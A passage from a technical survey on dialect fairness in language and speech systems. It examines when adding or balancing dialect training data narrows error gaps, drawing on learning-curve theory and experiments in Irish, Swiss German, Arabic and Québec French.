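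Differences in label noise and in the amount of training data can cancel out. A dialect with noisy labels and plenty of data may have the same error as a standard variety with clean labels and little data. Adding data for both would then open a gap.

According to Proposition 1 in the same paper, if the noise differs between two groups, no model can have the same expected error for both unless it gets additional information, or has more bias or variance than the best possible model. If a dialect's transcripts are less consistent than the standard's and nobody improves them, the only way to equalise the scores is to make the system worse for standard speakers.

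Noisy labels also make each example less informative. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that a group with noisier outcomes needs more data to reduce estimation error by the same amount. A dialect without settled spelling may therefore need both a larger corpus and more careful labelling than the standard variety.

Chen and colleagues explicitly leave out the problem of prejudiced labels. If annotators consistently mark harmless posts in African American English (AAE) as hateful, a model can learn to reproduce their labels perfectly, and both its measured error and the gap would be zero. The formula can help with complaints about poor service, but it cannot detect covert dialect bias that is also in the labels.

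Two of the paper's experiments show the difference between a shortage of examples and a shortage of information. In one, researchers predicted book ratings from 13,244 reviews, only 18% of which were of books by women. The squared error was 0.358 for women's books and 0.224 for men's. When the researchers kept the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raised the number for women's books from a tenth of that to an equal number, the error for women's books fell well below the error for men's.

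In the other experiment, researchers predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes. Among cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and the researchers estimated that notes from more patients would not reduce it. They recommended adding laboratory results and more detailed medical histories instead. A team working on dialects in the same position would need to record more about each utterance, such as its context, before recording more utterances.

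### When to stop collecting

A learning curve plots error against the number of training examples. Chen and colleagues assume that, once there are enough examples, each group's curve has this form:

error_a(n_a) = α_a / n_a^β_a + δ_a

The first term shrinks as the number of examples, n_a, grows. The second, δ_a, is the noise and bias that remain even with unlimited data.

In an invented example, a system's error is 6% on the standard variety and 9 + 200/√n percent on a dialect, where n is the number of dialect examples.

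| Dialect examples | Dialect error | Gap with the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 19% | 13 points |
| 10,000 | 11% | 5 points |
| 40,000 | 10% | 4 points |
| Unlimited | 9% | 3 points |

Going from 400 to 10,000 examples removes eight points of error, but the next 30,000 remove only one. If the team wants a gap of 2 points, no amount of data will achieve it, and at 10,000 examples the team should already be asking whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Because of the square root, halving the part of the error above the floor takes four times as much data. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) derives a curve with this exponent of 1/2 for one type of problem, and notes that problems with many dimensions tend to have smaller exponents, which make progress even slower.

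With a floor of 9%, the team has reason to stop collecting data, but it can't tell from the floor whether to change the model or the labels, because δ combines bias and noise. Chen and colleagues suggest separating the two by training a different type of model and comparing the results, after allowing for variance. Noise is the same for every model tested on the same data, so if the second model has a lower floor, some of the first model's error was bias.

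In practice, the team has to estimate the formula. It can train on parts of a pilot corpus, fit a curve to the results and extend the curve to larger sizes. In the invented example, suppose the pilot has 400 examples and the team trains on 100, 200 and all 400 of them. The table compares the true curve with another that fits the pilot results almost as well.

| Dialect examples | True error: 9 + 200/√n | Alternative: 5.5 + 148/n^0.4 |
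|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| 200 | 23.1% | 23.3% |
| 400 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 10,000 | 11.0% | 9.2% |
| 40,000 | 10.0% | 7.6% |
| Unlimited | 9.0% | 5.5% |

The two curves never differ by more than about 0.2 points in the pilot, and random variation in a single training run could easily produce a larger difference. But the true curve leaves a permanent gap of 3 points, while the alternative implies that the dialect will eventually overtake the standard. A team that believed the alternative would keep collecting data in the hope of closing the gap, even though more data cannot close it.

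Real learning curves cause the same difficulty. Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, fitted four types of curve to an image classifier's results on up to 600,000 images and used them to estimate how many images it would need to reach 67% accuracy. It needed 900,000. The curves' accuracy forecasts were wrong by only 1 to 6%, but their estimates of the data needed were wrong by 120,000 to 310,000 images. When a learning curve is nearly flat, a small error in predicted accuracy leads to a large error in the estimate of data needed. Lucas and colleagues advise collecting data in up to five rounds and refitting the curve after each. They also suggest fitting several types of curve, since some usually overestimate the data needed and others underestimate it.

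Some learning curves do not have this shape. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) found that about 14% of curves for tabular data either got worse at some point as data increased or did not show steadily diminishing returns. But extrapolation may be easier when a team starts from a pretrained model. In *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025), a study of chest X-rays, the slope of the curve at about 50 examples was a good predictor of where performance would level off. Speech corpora may need to be far larger before any floor is visible. In *Monsoon* (2026), errors in Hindi, Tamil and Telugu were still falling with the full corpus of about 3,500 hours per language.

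Variance also makes the gap uncertain. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 101 models on resampled versions of the same data about criminal reoffending. For nearly a quarter of the people in the test data, the models split almost evenly between the two possible predictions. A team that trains one system on a small dialect corpus may therefore measure a gap that would have been larger or smaller with another sample. Repeatedly resampling the corpus and retraining, as Cooper and colleagues did, would show how much the gap varies.

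### A dialect's own data and everyone else's

The invented curve depends only on the number of dialect examples, but most systems learn from several varieties at once. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, added a term for the total:

error_g = σ_g² / n_g^p + τ_g² / n^q + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of examples from group g, and n is the total across all groups. A large σ_g means the group needs its own data, while a large τ_g means data from any group will help. τ_g is zero if a team trains a separate model on each dialect, and σ_g is zero if dialect makes no difference to the task.

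German speech recognition probably lies in between. *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (2025) compared transcripts by Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, with human ones. Whisper got 86% of the words that the dialect and Standard German share right, but made errors on 63% of the dialect-specific words. A recogniser can learn the shared words from Standard German recordings, but it has to learn the others from recordings of the dialect itself or of another dialect that uses them.

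Rolf and colleagues also calculated the mix that gives the lowest average error across the whole population. If γ_g is the group's share of the population, its best share of the training data is:

share_g = (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) / sum of the same quantity over all groups

Suppose a tenth of a country's people speak a dialect, the dialect and the standard have the same σ, and p is 1. The dialect should then get √0.1 / (√0.1 + √0.9), or 25%, of the data. This is well above its 10% share of the population but well below the 50% it would have in a balanced corpus. Equal amounts would be best only if the dialect's σ² were nine times the standard's. The calculation minimises average error, so a team that cares more about the gap could reasonably give the dialect more data.

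Giving existing examples more weight is a weaker remedy than collecting new ones. Rolf and colleagues tried it on five datasets and found that it could help when a group had very few examples, though less than a better mix of data. On book reviews it made results worse. These results are a reason for caution about corpora that reach equal sizes by repeating sentences.

A balanced corpus does not guarantee a smaller gap. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) shows mathematically that one model trained on equally large groups can have a wider gap than separate models would. However, when Chen and colleagues trained separate models, errors rose for both groups because each model had less data. Both findings can be true because pooling data can reduce errors for both groups but reduce them more for one.

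The formula describes the general trends in all five datasets, but the estimates of its parameters are unstable. Rolf and colleagues drew ten pilot samples, each with 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books, and used each sample to recommend a mix for a collection of 40,000 reviews. The recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%. A dialect corpus is often smaller than one of these pilot samples, so the formula is better for thinking about a collection than for setting quotas.

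Additional data can do harm, although the formula implies that it never does. Rolf and colleagues found a counterexample when they trained a model to recognise malignant skin lesions, using images from several studies. One study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 were benign. Leaving them out raised the model's score on the other studies' images from 0.890 to 0.905, where 1 is perfect. Similarly, in the Yorùbá translation experiment, adding another 10,000 standard sentence pairs lowered the scores for every variety.

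### When the mix of data matters

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to predict, without training dozens of models, whether a group needs its own data. Before a model answers, it turns the input into a list of numbers, called its internal representation. If the same request produces similar numbers in dialect and in the standard variety, whatever the model learns from one should also work for the other, and the mix of varieties in the fine-tuning data should matter little. If the numbers are very different, the model needs examples of both. Alloula and colleagues call this the latent separation hypothesis.

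They measure separation with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two groups give to any set of representations. It is 0 if the groups' representations have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap. They compare inputs with the same correct answer, so that a difference in how often each answer occurs does not count as separation. If the distance is at most ε for every answer, and two models share a representation but learned their final layer from different mixes, then for each group a:

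|accuracy_1(a) − accuracy_2(a)| ≤ 2ε + |accuracy_1 − accuracy_2|

With a distance of 0.02 and a one-point difference in overall accuracy, changing the mix can shift a group's accuracy by at most 5 points. The theorem guarantees that the mix has little effect when separation is low, but it does not prove that the effect is large when separation is high.

To test the hypothesis, Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned models on a fixed number of examples and varied one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They began with a model that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even. Its representations separated digits below five from higher ones about twice as much as they separated red digits from green. As predicted, accuracy on the lower or higher digits dropped sharply when the fine-tuning data included few of them, but the mix of colours hardly affected accuracy.

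The same pattern appeared in chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments. When the team fine-tuned the whole model, raising a group's share of the data from 0% to 100% increased accuracy by 3.4 points when X-rays were grouped by angle, but only 0.4 points when they were grouped by the patient's sex. When comments were grouped by whether they mentioned sexual orientation, the increase was 9.4 points. In every dataset, accuracy tended to depend more on the mix of groups when the groups were more separated, although the correlation ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 across datasets, measures and training methods.

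Alloula and colleagues argue that simpler explanations fail, including the idea that the mix most affects the groups a model initially serves badly. That is less clear for text. In the online comments, the model's starting accuracy on a group had a correlation of 0.93 with how much that group's results changed. This is close to the highest correlation they report for separation in any test, 0.95 for large pretrained X-ray models. The comments are the dataset most like dialect data, and a team could have predicted the changes there well by testing the model on each group.

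The evidence that separation causes the sensitivity is also weak, and Alloula and colleagues call it preliminary. They trained an X-ray model to keep its groups closer together, which lowered their separation from 0.995 to 0.87 and removed the mix's effect on accuracy, which had been about one point. But overall accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the training changed much more than separation. At a separation of 0.87, the theorem allows any change in accuracy, so it cannot explain the result.

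Separation is also hard to measure, and small samples make it look larger than it is. The team measured each number in the representation separately and averaged the distances, which can miss differences that appear only in combinations of numbers. A low estimate therefore does not guarantee that the mix is unimportant.

None of these tests involved dialects, but *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* (2026) found that language models distinguish Arabic dialects while separating them less than they separate distinct languages. If the hypothesis holds for dialects, the mix of Arabic varieties should matter less than the mix of languages in a multilingual model.

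However, similar representations do not mean equal service. The AAE problems on which Yang's models lost the most accuracy had internal representations closer to those of the standard versions than noisy or translated text did. This does not contradict the hypothesis, which concerns the effect of changing the mix, not the size of the gap.

The tests also kept the total amount of data fixed, so they measure the effect of replacing standard sentences with dialect sentences. A team with money for a new corpus would be adding sentences, a case Alloula and colleagues leave to future work. They warn that people could misuse their findings to avoid paying for data on marginalised groups.

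### Unknown pretraining data and neighbouring dialects

Most dialect teams fine-tune a model that someone else pretrained, and they rarely know how much of the dialect was in its training data. They therefore don't know where on the learning curve they are starting. One formula discussed by Yan and colleagues accounts for this by replacing n, the number of training examples, with d + n, where d could represent the number of examples the pretraining was equivalent to.

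In the invented example, the first 400 examples bring the dialect error down to 19%. If pretraining had already helped as much as 9,600 examples, the error would start at 11.04%, and 400 more would lower it to 11.00%. The team might conclude that dialect data do not help, when the model had already benefited from a lot of them. Counting pretraining as a number of examples is still a crude correction, because web text in a dialect does not teach a model the same things as labelled requests.

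The floor has a similar problem because it applies to only one way of training a model. A floor that fine-tuning cannot lower might still fall if the developer pretrained the model on more dialect. A team also cannot reliably predict this effect from the developer's pretraining results. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed attempts to predict task performance from pretraining loss and found that only 39% of cases closely fit a straight-line trend.

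Rolf and colleagues' formula counts every example from another group equally, however closely the dialects are related. By that formula, a Bernese sentence would help a Zürich system as much as a sentence from Valais. In practice, how much one dialect's data helps another depends on the pair. *ATLAS* (2025) measured this transfer between 38 languages, in 1,444 combinations, and found that training on one language can either help or interfere with another. Doing the same for the 25 city dialects in MADAR would take 600 measurements, one for each direction between every two cities.

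## What happened when dialect data were added or balanced

Few teams have measured the gap between groups of speakers both before and after changing a system's training data. The most complete tests date from 2023 and used speech and translation models that are now old, but other teams ran related tests in 2025 and 2026.

### General data and dialect data

Kantharuban and colleagues compared translation for 30 dialects and speech recognition for 33, and looked for what the better-served dialects had in common. The table gives the correlations with performance, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The published signs for speech are reversed here so that a positive number always means better performance. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

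| | Translation into the dialect | Translation out of the dialect | Speech, multilingual models | Speech, single-language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar vocabulary | 0.48* | 0.69* | 0.70* | 0.57* |
| Similar vowels | – | – | 0.49* | 0.63* |
| Total wealth | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Wealth per person | 0.16 | 0.31* | −0.44* | −0.16 |
| Population | 0.04 | −0.13 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Human development | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.23 | −0.09 |

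Only similarity to the standard or best-served dialect predicted performance consistently. Higher wealth per person was associated with slightly better translation out of a dialect but worse speech recognition. One would expect this pattern if the models had learned almost entirely from one variety and performed better on other varieties the more they resembled it. However, the results provide little evidence for or against the social view, because the wealth and development figures were national and so could not distinguish people in Cairo from Sa'idi speakers in the same country.

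Kantharuban and colleagues also write that more training data, by which they mean general training data, makes the dialect gap worse. Two varieties of Mandarin scored about the same as each other in Meta's NLLB and in OpusMT, a smaller system from the University of Helsinki. In Google's translator, which handled Mandarin better overall, one variety scored significantly higher than the other. Finnish showed a similar pattern. But the three systems also differ in size and design, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of data. The pattern was reversed in speech recognition, where the worst performer, OpenAI's Whisper, varied most between dialects.

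In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned the translation models NLLB and OpusMT on Low German and on Vernacular Malay, the everyday form of Malay, using thirty amounts of data and nine training runs for each amount. In some cases a small amount of data closed the performance gap completely, while in others the gains were marginal. OpusMT improved quickly on Vernacular Malay, but NLLB hardly improved. With the same Low German data, OpusMT got better at translating into English but remained poor at translating into Low German.

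So a stronger general model may leave dialect speakers further behind, and dialect data may or may not help them catch up. Each amount of data was tested in nine runs, so the differences between the curves are unlikely to be due to chance. A team therefore cannot assume that the amount of data that worked for one model will work for another, or even for the same language pair in the other direction.

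The effect also depends on the kind of data added. Kantharuban and colleagues fine-tuned two speech models on Bengali, Georgian and Tamil sentences read aloud by volunteers. Recognition improved almost only for scripted speech, and one of the models, Whisper, sometimes got worse at conversation. All three languages are diglossic, meaning that their formal standard differs from everyday speech, so a corpus of read sentences can bias a recogniser towards the standard even when dialect speakers recorded it.

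In DialectBench, Faisal and colleagues made a broader but rougher comparison between models trained only on English examples and models fine-tuned on each variety's own data. The table shows average scores for a multilingual version of BERT and the average relative gap between each variety and the best-resourced variety in its group.

| Task | Average score, English training | Average score, own data | Gap, English training | Gap, own data |
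|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing sentences | 61.6 | 76.2 | 15.7% | 26.4% |
| Labelling parts of speech | 69.5 | 89.8 | 6.7% | 6.2% |

Scores rose substantially on both tasks, but the gap widened in parsing and barely changed in labelling. Faisal and colleagues attribute this to dialect training data that vary in quality and quantity. That is probably part of the explanation, but the averages are not robust. The before and after figures may not cover the same varieties, since many had no parsing data of their own, and a single large gap, such as the Arabic group's 94%, can shift an average.

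Some of the failures probably came from how a model was trained rather than from the corpus. A second model, XLM-R, scored 56.1 on parsing one variety of Norwegian after training on English, but only 8.3 after fine-tuning on the Norwegian itself. BERT scored 78.4 with the same Norwegian data, so judging the corpus by XLM-R alone would have been misleading. Faisal and colleagues suspect that they had not adjusted XLM-R's training settings enough.

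### Twelve Irish speech recognisers

Irish has no spoken standard for developers to start from before adding dialects. Its three main dialects are those of Ulster in the north, Connacht in the west and Munster in the south. In *Towards dialect-inclusive recognition in a low-resource language*, Lonergan, Qian and colleagues (2023) asked whether training a speech recogniser on equal amounts of speech from each dialect would make it work equally well for all three groups of speakers.

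They fine-tuned the same pretrained model, Meta's XLS-R, on twelve mixtures of speech data. The smaller balanced corpus had 16 hours of read speech from each dialect and about 5 hours from non-native speakers. They then added 30 hours of mostly conversational broadcast speech from one dialect at a time, and finally from all three. The table gives the word error rates (WER) and the gap between Ulster and Munster.

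| Training data | Hours | Ulster | Connacht | Munster | Gap in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small balanced corpus | 53.5 | 37.4 | 32.5 | 30.7 | 6.7 | 22% |
| With 30 hours of Ulster | 83.5 | 31.0 | 28.6 | 25.8 | 5.2 | 20% |
| With 30 hours of Connacht | 83.5 | 34.9 | 28.8 | 26.3 | 8.6 | 33% |
| With 30 hours of Munster | 83.5 | 34.5 | 28.2 | 23.6 | 10.9 | 46% |
| Large balanced corpus | 143.5 | 26.3 | 23.7 | 20.0 | 6.3 | 32% |

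Balancing the data across dialects did not make error rates equal. Increasing the data from 53.5 to 143.5 hours reduced errors per hundred words by 11.1 for Ulster speakers and 10.7 for Munster speakers, so the absolute gap shrank slightly. But the relative gap widened, as Ulster speakers had 22% more errors than Munster speakers before the increase and 32% more after it.

Adding only Ulster speech was the only change that narrowed the gap by both measures, and it did not make results worse for the other groups. The average error rate for all speakers was 28.5% with extra Ulster speech, compared with 29.1% with extra Munster speech and 30.4% with extra Connacht speech. Munster speakers also did better with 30 more hours of Ulster speech than with 30 more hours of Connacht speech.

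For Connacht speakers, their own dialect was the least useful of the three additions, although the differences were small. To see how much the dialects depend on one another, Lonergan and colleagues also removed one at a time from the large corpus:

| Training data | Ulster | Connacht | Munster |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three dialects | 26.3 | 23.7 | 20.0 |
| Without Ulster | 46.1 | 28.0 | 22.8 |
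| Without Connacht | 29.4 | 30.5 | 24.3 |
| Without Munster | 29.2 | 29.2 | 35.8 |

Connacht speakers lost almost as much when Munster speech was removed (5.5 points) as when their own was (6.8). Munster speakers lost 15.8 points without their own dialect and only 4.3 without Connacht's. These systems also had a third less data, which raises errors for all speakers. In a smaller version of the experiment, the team kept the total at about 37 hours by adding more speech from the remaining dialects. Munster speakers then lost 0.6 points without Connacht speech, and Connacht speakers lost 3.9 without Munster speech.

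Munster recordings therefore help Connacht speakers more than Connacht recordings help Munster speakers. Connacht recordings helped least overall, although Lonergan and colleagues had expected them to help speakers of all dialects most. They see Connacht as a middle dialect, which fits its location between Ulster and Munster. Perhaps training on Ulster and Munster speech covers most features of Connacht speech, while Connacht speech contains fewer of the features peculiar to Ulster or Munster, but nobody has tested this.

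Because of this transfer, weighting the data makes more sense here than balancing it. Connacht speakers benefit considerably from Munster recordings as well as their own, but Ulster speakers benefit less from recordings of the other two dialects. Lonergan and colleagues plan to collect Ulster speech first and suggest that some extra Munster speech might follow, since it would help both Munster and Connacht speakers.

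Ulster speakers had an error rate of 26.3% with the large balanced corpus and 31.0% with the smaller corpus weighted towards them, even though the gap between dialects was larger with the balanced corpus. Because the two corpora differed in size as well as weighting, these results don't show the effect of weighting alone. The team did not compare 90 new hours divided equally between dialects with 90 new hours mostly from Ulster, which would have shown this.

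It is also unclear why Ulster does worst. Isolation can't be the whole reason, because Munster depends on its own recordings nearly as much and has the lowest error rate. The test set held only about 50 minutes of speech per dialect, so the Ulster speakers in it may by chance have been harder to transcribe. This would affect the size of the gap but not the comparisons between mixtures, which were all tested on the same recordings. However, each mixture was trained only once, so a difference of half a point between two of them means little.

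### Seven Swiss regions with equal hours

Switzerland has a much larger balanced corpus, *STT4SG-350* (Plüss, Deriu and colleagues, 2023). To create it, 316 people read Standard German sentences on a screen, translated them into their own dialect and recorded the translations, producing 343 hours of speech with Standard German text. Each of the seven regions contributed roughly 50 hours, although Valais has about 100,000 German speakers and Zürich about 1.6 million. The training set has 33 to 35 hours per region, and for the test set, speakers from every region recorded the same 3,515 sentences.

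Identical sentences make this one of the fairest dialect tests available, though reading from a Standard German prompt probably brings the speech closer to the standard than ordinary conversation is. The published baseline has an average WER of 14.0%. The regional scores come from two other studies. In *Swiss German Speech to Text Evaluation* (2022), Schraner, Scheller and colleagues used the test recordings to assess four commercial systems and two of their own, which they had trained on older, very uneven data that included SwissDial and 293 hours from the cantonal parliament in Bern. In *Dialect Transfer for Swiss German Speech Translation* (2023), Paonessa, Schraner and colleagues trained models on the new balanced data. The table compares the WER of the better model from the 2022 study with that of the best model from the 2023 study. Both are versions of XLS-R.

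| Region | Uneven training data | Balanced training data |
|---|---|---|
| Central Switzerland | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| Zürich | 13.4% | 14.9% |
| Graubünden | 14.3% | 15.0% |
| Bern | 15.7% | 18.3% |
| Basel | 16.3% | 16.6% |
| Eastern Switzerland | 16.5% | 16.9% |
| Valais | 17.8% | 16.2% |

The earlier model was about three times as large and used a language model trained on 67 million German sentences, so its mostly lower error rates are unsurprising. The exception is Valais, where the smaller model with balanced data made fewer errors and the region moved from last place to fourth. Bern lost its huge data advantage and fell to last. The gap between the best and worst regions shrank from 4.5 points to 3.6. The two models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of balancing the data, but it seems to have helped Valais, which previously had the least.

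The amount of training data did not fully determine error rates. Schraner and colleagues had 10 times as much training speech from Zürich, and 45 times as much from Bern, as from Central Switzerland, yet Central Switzerland had the lowest error rate.

The Valais result has a complication that readers of these tables should know about. All the Valais test speakers were women, because the team could not recruit any men there in time. Gender itself is probably harmless, since the better of Schraner's models had almost the same average BLEU for men (66.1) and women (65.9). The small number of speakers is more worrying. Each region had about ten, and speakers' individual averages had a standard deviation of 7.2 BLEU. For two groups of ten, that gives the difference between regional averages a standard error of

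7.2 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 3.2

Two regions could easily differ by three BLEU points because of who happened to volunteer. With the uneven data, Valais scored 6.9 points below Central Switzerland, which is harder to explain by chance, but most of the other regional differences are smaller.

Paonessa and colleagues largely avoided this problem by training models on different data and testing them on the same speakers. They trained XLS-R on all seven regions, on all but one, and on only one. Each row gives that region's own BLEU scores.

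| Region | All seven regions | Without its own data | Only its own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel | 69.8 | 67.7 | 68.7 |
| Bern | 68.4 | 64.9 | 65.5 |
| Graubünden | 72.7 | 71.0 | 69.3 |
| Central Switzerland | 72.9 | 72.3 | 71.2 |
| Eastern Switzerland | 69.5 | 67.4 | 69.0 |
| Valais | 70.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| Zürich | 72.5 | 72.2 | 69.5 |

Adding about 34 hours of Valais speech raised the Valais score by 9.4 points, while adding the same amount of Zürich speech raised the Zürich score by only 0.3. This is the clearest evidence so far that an hour of recording can improve results far more in one dialect than in another, a difference that balancing a corpus does not take into account.

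A team could have predicted much of this from an old dialect survey, without training anything. Linguists had recorded 289 features of pronunciation, grammar and vocabulary at 565 places in Switzerland. Paonessa and colleagues compared places in pairs and averaged the results by region:

distance = features that differ / features recorded in both places

Valais was the most distant from the rest and Zürich was among the closest, which matches the gains. The survey distances also correctly predicted that models trained only on Bern would do badly in Graubünden and Eastern Switzerland, and that models trained only on either of those regions would do badly in Bern. But leaving out Basel speech hurt performance in the other regions more than Basel's distances suggested, at least in a model trained from scratch.

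Pretraining made a large difference to these results. When the team trained a model from scratch, removing Zürich's data lowered Zürich's score by 4.8 points, compared with 0.3 for the pretrained model, and removing Valais's data lowered Valais's score by 13.4. Training from scratch on one region alone gave scores near zero. XLS-R had been pretrained on 436,000 hours of speech in other languages, none of it Swiss German, and that was apparently enough for it to handle Zürich's dialect after training on recordings from neighbouring regions.

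Zürich speech is still useful, partly because it helps other regions. In the models trained from scratch, leaving it out lowered their scores by about 8% on average. Paonessa and colleagues compared only all of a region's data with none of it, so they could not tell corpus planners whether 5 hours from Valais would have brought most of the gain.

Valais did slightly better with its own data alone than with data from all seven regions. This is not a general rule, since in Whisper it did much worse with only its own data (54.9 against 62.2). A later paper, *Swiss German Speech Translation and the Curse of Multidialectality*, by Bär, DeMarco and Labaka, also found that training on several dialects together tends to lower the scores for single dialects. Its best system still used all the Swiss German data available, because the benefit of more data outweighed the harm from mixing dialects. Adding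 Standard German lowered the score by 2.29 BLEU.

### Arabic speech in 2025 and 2026

Arabic has had less systematic testing of this kind, but the gap is still large. *Almieyar* (2026), a benchmark for six families of Arabic dialects, covers 12 recognisers. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o-transcribe, had an average WER of 34.9%.

In *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Multi-Dialectal Arabic ASR via Whisper Fine-Tuning*, Özyilmaz, Coler and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) fine-tuned a small version of Whisper on Gulf, Levantine, Iraqi, Egyptian and Maghrebi speech from YouTube. Their source had 385 hours of Egyptian but only 13 of Iraqi and 17 of Maghrebi, so they used at most 20 hours of each dialect. They trained a separate model for each dialect and one on all five, each with and without earlier training on Modern Standard Arabic.

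Training first on Modern Standard Arabic helped with the standard but not much with the dialects. Using a fifth of the standard data cut the word error rate on the standard by almost 10 points, and adding the other four fifths cut it by about 6 more, to 45.9%, a flattening that theory predicts. After fine-tuning on dialect speech, the models' average error on the standard rose to 58.7%, which undid most of the gain. On each dialect's test set, Özyilmaz and colleagues found no significant difference between models first trained on the standard and models trained without it.

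The model trained on all five dialects came close to the separate ones, whose error rates were 8.42% lower on average, and it can be used without knowing in advance where a speaker is from. But the average WER across all the test sets, including dialects a model had not been trained on, was above 80%, so it is hard to say what any of these models would be good for. The team trained the models on YouTube subtitles and did not standardize spelling, so some of those errors may be spelling differences rather than misrecognized words.

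Hamed (2026), in *What Is in a WER?*, found that fine-tuning Whisper on a Sudanese Arabic corpus improved results for new speakers from that corpus but brought no significant gain on a second set of Sudanese recordings. Gains measured only on recordings from a system's own corpus may therefore not carry over to other recordings of the same dialect. The model may have learned the corpus's topics, microphones and transcription habits as well as the dialect. The Irish and Swiss tests used different speakers for training and testing, but that alone would not have ruled out this problem. The Swiss baseline is more convincing on this point because it also beat the best published results on two other Swiss German test sets.

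Hamed also found that the large version of Whisper, without Sudanese fine-tuning, matched the fine-tuned small version on word errors but not on character errors. For a Sudanese user, switching to a larger general model could therefore reduce word errors about as much as fine-tuning a small model on a new corpus.

Balancing Arabic data also requires deciding what to balance. A system trained on equal hours of Gulf and Maghrebi speech could still work much worse for one country in each family than for its neighbours. In *Almieyar*, error rates differed by up to 16.8 points between Maghrebi dialects and up to 12.8 between Gulf ones. Sullivan, Elmadany and colleagues (2026) warn in *Arab Voices* that mixing dialects indiscriminately can work less well than choosing related ones to learn from. They have put 31 speech datasets into a common format and set aside five hours of training speech and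 one hour of test speech for each of 14 varieties. That would be enough for at least a small Arabic version of the Irish experiment.

### Québec French in language models

The newest tests concern chatbots' underlying language models rather than speech. Khan, Saidani and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models*, continued the pretraining of three models on 87 million tokens of Québec French, from novels and newspapers to web forums. They tested the models on four sets of Québec French questions and four of general French. After six passes through the text, these were the average changes:

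| Model | Québec French | General French |
|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM, 1.35 billion parameters | +4.5 | +3.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | +1.2 | −8.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | +1.7 | +13.0 |

Khan and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can narrow the dialect gap. The individual scores give much less reason for confidence. They used macro-F1, which calculates a score for each possible answer and averages them. If a model always gives the same answer, and that answer is right in a share p of the questions, then with k possible answers its score is

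macro-F1 = (1/k) × 2p / (1 + p)

In one test, models pick the grammatical sentence from a pair. The first option is right 48% of the time, so always choosing it would score 32.4. The larger Llama got that score both before and after training. In another test, models choose among ten definitions for a regional expression, and always giving the same answer would score about 1.8. The smaller Llama got that score before training, and CroissantLLM got it after. These models were probably not choosing between the options.

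CroissantLLM's average gain also came entirely from one test, in which it judged whether single sentences were grammatical. Its average score on the other three tests fell slightly. The larger Llama improved on both tests of regional vocabulary, but its scores were still about what random guessing would produce.

A follow-up from November 2026 is much better designed. Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, trained nine models on exactly 30 million tokens each and averaged three runs. They scored each model by the probability it assigned to the possible answers, so the scores no longer depended on the model writing its choice in the right form. They also paired the test of Québec expressions with a matching test of standard French ones. Each model had one version trained on formal text (literature, Wikipedia and news) and another trained on informal text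 (mostly forums and comments). The table shows changes in the expression scores.

| Model | Québec score at start | Québec, formal text | Standard, formal text | Québec, informal text | Standard, informal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM 1.35B | 27.5 | +8.2 | +2.0 | +0.7 | +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 30.2 | +1.5 | +0.7 | −3.4 | +4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.5 | +0.6 | +0.3 | −4.0 | +5.3 |
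| Llama 3.2 1B | 31.9 | +1.4 | +0.4 | −4.3 | +2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.7 | +1.4 | −1.1 | −4.3 | +6.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −6.1 | +3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.7 | +1.5 | −0.2 | −3.8 | +6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9 | −1.4 | −0.3 | −3.3 | +5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 39.1 | −2.2 | −0.9 | −7.8 | +6.5 |

Only one of the nine models, CroissantLLM, gained much. The other eight gained an average of 0.4 points from formal text, and the two that started with the highest scores got worse. Khan and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on how well a model already knows the dialect. The table supports a weaker version of this, because CroissantLLM is also the only model built specifically for French and English, and the starting score made hardly any difference among the next six models.

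Training on informal text, in this case forum posts and comments, made eight of the nine models worse at Québec expressions and all nine better at standard ones. This is surprising because most people would collect that kind of text if they wanted real Québec French. Testing the models only on standard French would have shown the improvement but not the decline.

The choice of test explains part of this. The expressions came from collections of regional language, which tend to favour traditional sayings, and the literature in the corpus dates from 1800 to 1960. When Khan and colleagues left the literature out of CroissantLLM's training, the score fell from 33.7 to 28.3, almost back to where it had started. Leaving out Wikipedia, which had twice as much text, changed nothing. They suggest that the old books contain the expressions and the forums mostly do not. If so, the experiment shows that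 a model can learn traditional sayings from old literature, but not that forum posts are useless for understanding people who write on forums, since none of the tests measured that.

Adding more of the same mixture also made little difference. Doubling the training text from 30 to 60 million tokens, half formal and half informal, raised CroissantLLM's score from 33.7 to 33.8, while 30 million tokens of formal text alone gave 35.7. Comparing two amounts cannot establish the minimum amount of text needed, but a team with this corpus would have gained more by separating out the formal text than by adding more of both kinds.

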